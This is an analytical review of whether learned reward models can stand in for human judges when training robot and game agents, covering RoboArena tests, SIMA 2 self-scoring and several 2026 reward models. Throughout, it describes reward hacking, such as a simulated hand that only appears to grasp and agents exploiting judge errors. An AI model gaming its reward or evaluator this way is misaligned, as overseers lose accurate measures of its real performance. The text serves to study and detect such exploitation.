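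## Whether a learned reward model can replace the human judge

A reward model already scores the agent at every step of reinforcement learning, so researchers could save a lot of human time by also using that score to decide whether the agent has improved. But training pushes the agent to raise this score whether or not its behaviour gets better.

### What the rising score in the Playhouse shows

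*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the reward predicted by the learned model for the BC+RL agent rose about as much on held-out episodes as on those it was trained on. This rules out memorisation of the training episodes as the explanation, but the increase could still come from errors in the reward model, which scored both sets.

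If the modelled utility $\hat U$ is the true utility $U$ plus an error $e$, the gain from training is

$$\Delta\hat U=\Delta U+\Delta e.$$

Suppose training raises the true utility by 1 and also teaches the agent to hold objects up in front of its face, which the reward model overrates by 2. The agent can do this in any house, so its score rises by 3 on both sets of episodes. The held-out curve shows that the gain carries over to new instructions, but not how much of the gain is an increase in true utility.

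Reward model errors that look harmless on recordings can become serious in training, because the agent is rewarded for finding them. Suppose there are 100 equally good ways to put down a cup, and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring method is overrated by about 2.5, or by about 3.2 if there are 1,000 methods. The agent's score therefore rises as it searches, even though all the methods are equally good.

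### A hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI described a well-known case of reward hacking in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), its public account of Christiano and colleagues' work. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

In OpenAI's experiment, the human raters mistook an empty robot hand for one holding the object, and the reward model learned the same mistake. Even a model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would have rewarded the empty hand, and measuring its agreement with them would not have revealed the error. OpenAI added visual cues to the scene so that the raters could judge depth more easily.

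In the *CriticHack* trials, the reward model scored attempts in which the robot picked up the wrong object above real successes, even though a person could easily see the mistake. Comparing the model's scores with people's judgements reveals this kind of error, as long as the comparison includes the behaviour that training produces.

### Three reward models against RoboArena's evaluators

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three reward models on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six recorded attempts. The evaluator who ran the attempts had scored each one from 0 to 100. The researchers added up each reward model's scores over each recording, then compared the totals for every pair of attempts with different human scores. Preference-ordering accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the attempt with the higher human score also had the higher total.

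The three models learned to judge in different ways:

- ReWind learned from expert demonstrations. Its target for each frame was the share of the recording that had elapsed, or zero if the frame came from an artificially spoiled copy.
- GVL needs no robot training. It gives a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, the frames in random order and asks it to score each one.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically constructed progress labels. It also receives a picture of the finished task.

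On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77. It fell to the low or middle 0.6 range for turning objects and pouring. On the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard with an eraser, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If each tool-use task supplied one independent pair, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the weakest result may be no better than guessing, and the differences between models on these tasks may be due to chance.

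The researchers also recorded their own robot, which had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another recording, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, but the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The models had apparently learned to recognise movement towards a goal without learning which mistakes people mind.

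Some of the disagreement in the larger test may come from adding up the scores. Suppose a robot quickly gets most of the way through a task and then drops the object. A correct judge scores ten frames of the recording as 20, 40, 60, then 80 six times, then 0, for a total of 600. A slower robot that makes steady progress and succeeds gets 10, 20, 30 and so on to 100, for a total of 550. The failed attempt gets the higher total even though every frame is scored correctly. However, adding up the scores can't explain why they kept rising while nuts were landing on the table.

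### How much of the disagreement could be the raters' fault

A reward model cannot get full marks against imperfect raters. If the raters order 90% of pairs correctly, a perfect reward model will score 90%, because it will disagree with them on every pair they got wrong. More generally, if the model is right with probability $a$, the raters are right with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated, the measured agreement is

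$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.9, a measured accuracy of 0.77 corresponds to a real accuracy of about 0.84, and 0.62 corresponds to 0.65, so correcting for rater error widens the gap between simple and difficult tasks. Rater error alone could explain the 0.62 on tool use only if the evaluators ordered 62% of those pairs correctly. That seems unlikely, since they had just watched the attempts, but RoboArena has no second evaluator to check them against.

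The 90% limit applies only if the errors are unrelated. A reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes can score higher, as it could with the hidden hand. A model that judges better than the raters doesn't score higher for it, because its corrections count as errors. To check for these problems, researchers can have experts re-examine the disputed pairs, along with a sample of the undisputed ones in case the model and the raters were both wrong.

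### What happened when the model saw failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute the models' optimistic scores to a shortage of failures in the training data. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because researchers collect them for imitation learning and discard failed attempts. Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining.

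They began with written descriptions of common failures, condensed from the evaluators' comments on each task, but these made little difference. Adding recordings of robots failing improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes are easy to see. Accuracy on harder tasks improved only when the examples also showed how the score should fall over time. These examples raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

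Nobody had scored the failures frame by frame, so the researchers used GVL to generate the scores. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. This ensures that the two attempts are in the right order, but the score may still drop at the wrong moment.

The result supports their explanation for only one model, and doesn't show that ReWind or Dopamine would improve if they trained on failures. The examples also came from the tasks in the test, so GVL may have benefited from being told how robots tend to fail at each task. A new task would need new examples and more human judgement.

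The position paper also answers several objections, including that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the web. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy reply that these accidents don't show which robot behaviours people want to penalise. Their experiment supports this, since GPT-5's training data presumably included spilled food, but scored recordings of robots still helped it.

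Another objection is that cameras miss signals such as force, touch and sound. The reply is that people judge the behaviour accurately without the robot's low-level signals. This reply is less convincing because RoboArena's evaluators ran the trials themselves, so they could hear a collision or look behind an object that blocked the camera's view. A fairer test would have new raters judge only the recordings that the models received. If their accuracy also fell on tool use, the cameras would be part of the problem.

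Some researchers would rather have the reward model output an uncertainty estimate than collect examples of dangerous failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy answer that a model given only successful examples cannot reliably estimate how often it will mistake a failure for a success. Others would use formal rules. A rule that the lid must never touch the bowl would have caught the collision that all three models missed, if a program could track both objects. Writing rules for everything that might go wrong in a kitchen is hard, but rules for a few serious mistakes could supplement a learned score.

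### Why frame order is a poor test

Researchers often use value-order correlation to test reward models without human judgements. They have the model score each frame in a recording of an expert, then calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. The expert makes steady progress, so later frames should score higher.

A model can get a perfect 1 on this test by scoring each frame according to how much time has passed. GVL prevents that shortcut by shuffling the frames, but the expert recordings still contain no failures. The test therefore can't measure whether the model would detect a mistake, such as knocking over a bowl on the way to the table.

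The same measure rates the worse judge higher on a failed attempt. Suppose a robot picks up a lid, carries it halfway and drops it on the bowl. A good judge might score five frames as 10, 30, 50, 20 and 5, which gives a correlation of −0.3 with frame order. A judge that missed the drop and gave 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would get a correlation of 1.

The measure is still useful for finding models that can't track progress on a task at all. But a high score shows only that the model can track progress when everything goes well, and an agent fails much of the time during reinforcement learning.

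### Four reward models from 2026

Several teams have tried to make up for the shortage of scored failures. *RoboReward* creates failures from recordings of successes. For example, it may pair a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", so that the video now shows a failure. It also cuts successful recordings short to show partial progress. The model then learns to score whole attempts from 1 to 5.

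*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) generates comparisons without new human judgements. The comparisons rank a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video that runs forwards above a copy that partly runs backwards. Robometer also learns to score the progress of each frame in successful recordings.

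*TOPReward* (2026) uses an existing vision-language model to compute the reward, without further training. It asks the model whether the robot has carried out the instruction and uses the probability of the answer as the reward.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses RoboReward's videos with new labels from GPT-5 mini, which scores single attempts, compares pairs, and judges answers to questions about the video. A smaller model learns from all of these labels.

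| Reward model | Training data | Human judgement used in training | Reported accuracy | Reported effect on policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored examples | RoboArena's progress scores | Average error of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Large gains on two real-robot tasks |
| Robometer | Over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot | Existing progress scores where available | Rank correlation 14% higher than earlier models | 2.4 to 4.5 times the success of the best alternatives |
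| TOPReward | None for the reward model | None | Competitive with trained reward models on progress | Better than ordinary cloning on six real-robot tasks |
| TrustRoboReward 4B | RoboReward's videos with new labels | Expert corrections to under 1% of groups | 77.96% on its own benchmark, against 78.09% for GPT-5 mini | Better than RoboReward on a benchmark called PAIBench-G |

The accuracy figures use different measures and recordings, so they can't be used to rank the models.

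RoboReward has the clearest comparison with a human judge. Training on its scores raised success to 50% in the toy-monkey experiment and 80% in the drawer experiment. The success rates were 75% and 90% when the robot was trained with rewards from a person, and only 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics.

RoboReward was therefore a usable substitute for the human judge, though perhaps somewhat worse. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so even the difference between 75% and 50% could be chance ($p\approx0.19$). The person also gave only a 1 or a 0 at the end of each attempt, while RoboReward gave a progress score. In the same team's simulations, robots learned faster from learned progress scores than from learned success labels, so a person who scored progress might have had a larger advantage over RoboReward.

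The simulations also compared reward models at different stages of training, and the more accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This could help researchers choose a reward model before running a robot. But most of the models were versions of one another, so the result may not hold for models that make different kinds of mistakes.

The 0.67 probably makes RoboReward look slightly better than it is. RoboReward built its test by having people confirm or reject proposed labels, and discarded every example they rejected. This removes wrong labels but also tends to remove doubtful cases, which a judge of new behaviour would have to decide.

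Training on artificial failures also helped less with real failures. For the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, adding artificial failures to the training data cut the average error on the whole test from 1.45 to 0.85. On RoboArena's recordings, which contain natural failures, the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. Most of the other failures in the test came from the same process as the artificial training data, so the improvement there is not surprising. This pattern fits Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's argument that synthetic failures should supplement real ones, not replace them.

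Robometer's wrong-instruction examples should train it to give no reward for the wrong task, but they did not prevent the wrong-object failures in the *CriticHack* trials, where Robometer supplied the reward. This may be because a randomly chosen video of another task can show a different room and robot, so the model can reject it without checking which object the robot picked up. Pairs that differ only in the object would be harder and more useful training examples.

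The gains that Liang and colleagues report are evidence that Robometer can help, but the *CriticHack* result shows that they don't extend safely to every policy and task. Robometer's training also assumes that an expert makes progress at a constant rate. The target for frame $t$ in a recording of $T$ frames is $t/T$, so a robot that hesitates for a few seconds is still labeled as getting closer to its goal.

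TOPReward takes little effort to try, but its scores depend on the prompt format and on which answer word the researchers choose, so they have to check both for each underlying model. To show progress within a recording, it also rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The best moment of a failed attempt then gets the same score as the end of a successful one, so researchers need the raw scores to compare attempts.

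Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's scores contradicted its direct comparisons in 20% of the training pairs, where the attempt with the lower score won. They kept the comparisons, which agreed better with human experts, and changed the scores as little as possible to fit. For example, if the comparisons ranked four attempts from worst to best and their scores were 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method would average the middle two scores and round up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

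This removes every reversal from the training data, but the middle attempts now have equal scores even though one of them won the comparison. More importantly, consistent labels can still be wrong. If GPT-5 mini preferred the attempt that spilled the nuts, the method would change the scores to match.

### Practice scored by Gemini

*SIMA 2* uses a reward model to let an agent practise without a person watching. Gemini, the model the agent is built on, takes a recording of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

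The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The team then tried the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. Over successive rounds of practice on a fixed set of tasks, the agent's average score rose steadily until it passed 50 on every task, and on some tasks it exceeded the scores of recorded human players.

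The chart of these gains uses the score from the training loop, so it has the same weakness as the modelled-reward curve in the Playhouse. The agent and the judge may also share blind spots because both are versions of Gemini. If both mistook one kind of berry for another, the agent would pick the wrong berries and still pass. Beating the human score also does not necessarily mean playing better, since people who pause or look around may lose points for unnecessary actions.

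Only a measure outside the training loop can confirm the gain in Gemini's score. For its main results in ASKA, the team used programs that read messages on the game's screen. In six other games, it had five people rate each recording independently, because raters did not always agree. Either method could show how much of the gain was real.

### Three tests and a panel of other judges

Wan and colleagues distinguish three ways to test an automated judge: whether it agrees with people on fixed recordings, whether it produces a better policy, and whether a policy can exploit it. The number of tests a judge has to pass depends on what it is used for.

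A learned judge that agrees with people is good enough for selecting training data or ranking finished policies, because nobody has optimised those recordings against it and its errors tend to average out. But researchers have to measure that agreement on the kind of recording the judge will score. With GE-Sim 2.0, one system in the survey, a judge's accuracy differed by eight points between real and generated video of the same tasks.

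When a reward model is used for training, the quality of the resulting policy matters more than the model's agreement with human judges. Few papers measure policy quality, because it requires a training run, and fewer still also report agreement for the same reward model. Exceptions such as *RoboReward* are useful because they show whether higher agreement leads to a better policy.

A reward model can pass both of these tests and fail the third. An accuracy of 95% gives little protection if the other 5% includes a mistake the agent can find and repeat in every episode. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily robot policies can exploit different judges. They cite evidence from language models that an independent panel may not confirm the gains measured by a weak judge, and that the gap between the two assessments widens as training continues.

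Their proposal is to use such a panel for robots. At each stage of training, researchers would take the attempts that the training judge passed and have them scored by other judges that the policy never trained on. They would report the share that the panel rejects, and compare the two gains:

$$\text{share of the gain confirmed}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training judge}}}.$$

Suppose a policy's success rate rises from 40% to 80% according to the training judge, but only from 42% to 52% according to the panel. The panel's 10-point gain is a quarter of the training judge's 40-point gain. A negative ratio would mean that the policy's success rate fell according to the panel while it rose according to the training judge. Researchers should report both gains along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training judge's gain is small.

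The panel's value depends on how independent its judges are. RoboReward, Robometer and TrustRoboReward are all built on versions of Qwen3-VL, and their training data overlaps, so a panel of RoboReward and TrustRoboReward could easily give high scores to a mistake that a policy learned from Robometer. Judges with different underlying models and camera views would be better. A few human raters would be better still, because they are the most likely to notice when a score no longer measures what it should.

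### How much human judgement a good model can save

Learned reward models cost less than human judges. They can score every frame of a million recordings, at any hour, and signal to an agent during an attempt that it is going wrong.

Saving human labeling work matters less in some robot experiments. *RoboReward*'s training runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a run could have as few as 86 attempts, which a person could label without much trouble. If that person's rewards produce a better policy than a model's, the work saved would not justify using the model.

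Consistency is one reason to replace human raters with a reward model. The model does not drift as human raters can, provided that researchers keep the underlying model and its instructions fixed. However, a judge such as GVL can give different scores to the same recording because it samples its answers at random. A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, so an agent can learn to exploit them.

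Researchers can have the reward model score every recording and people judge a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model's success rate. Suppose the model passes 70% of 1,600 recordings. People judge a random 200 of them and pass 62%, while the model passes 70% of the same 200. The model's rate on the sample is 8 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected success rate for the whole set is 62%. Wan and colleagues describe a similar method, SureSim, which corrects simulated results by the average difference between simulated and real trials.

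The correction removes the model's bias, but how much human work it saves depends on how often the model and the human judges disagree. If they disagree on 20% of recordings, 200 human verdicts plus the model's scores give an estimate only about as precise as 240 human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 5%, the estimate is about as precise as one from 650 human verdicts. Reward models with the accuracy that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy measured on tool use would save almost no human work.

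A reward model can do much of the scoring of familiar behaviour once it agrees closely with people. For a newly trained agent, people have to check a sample of that agent's own attempts.
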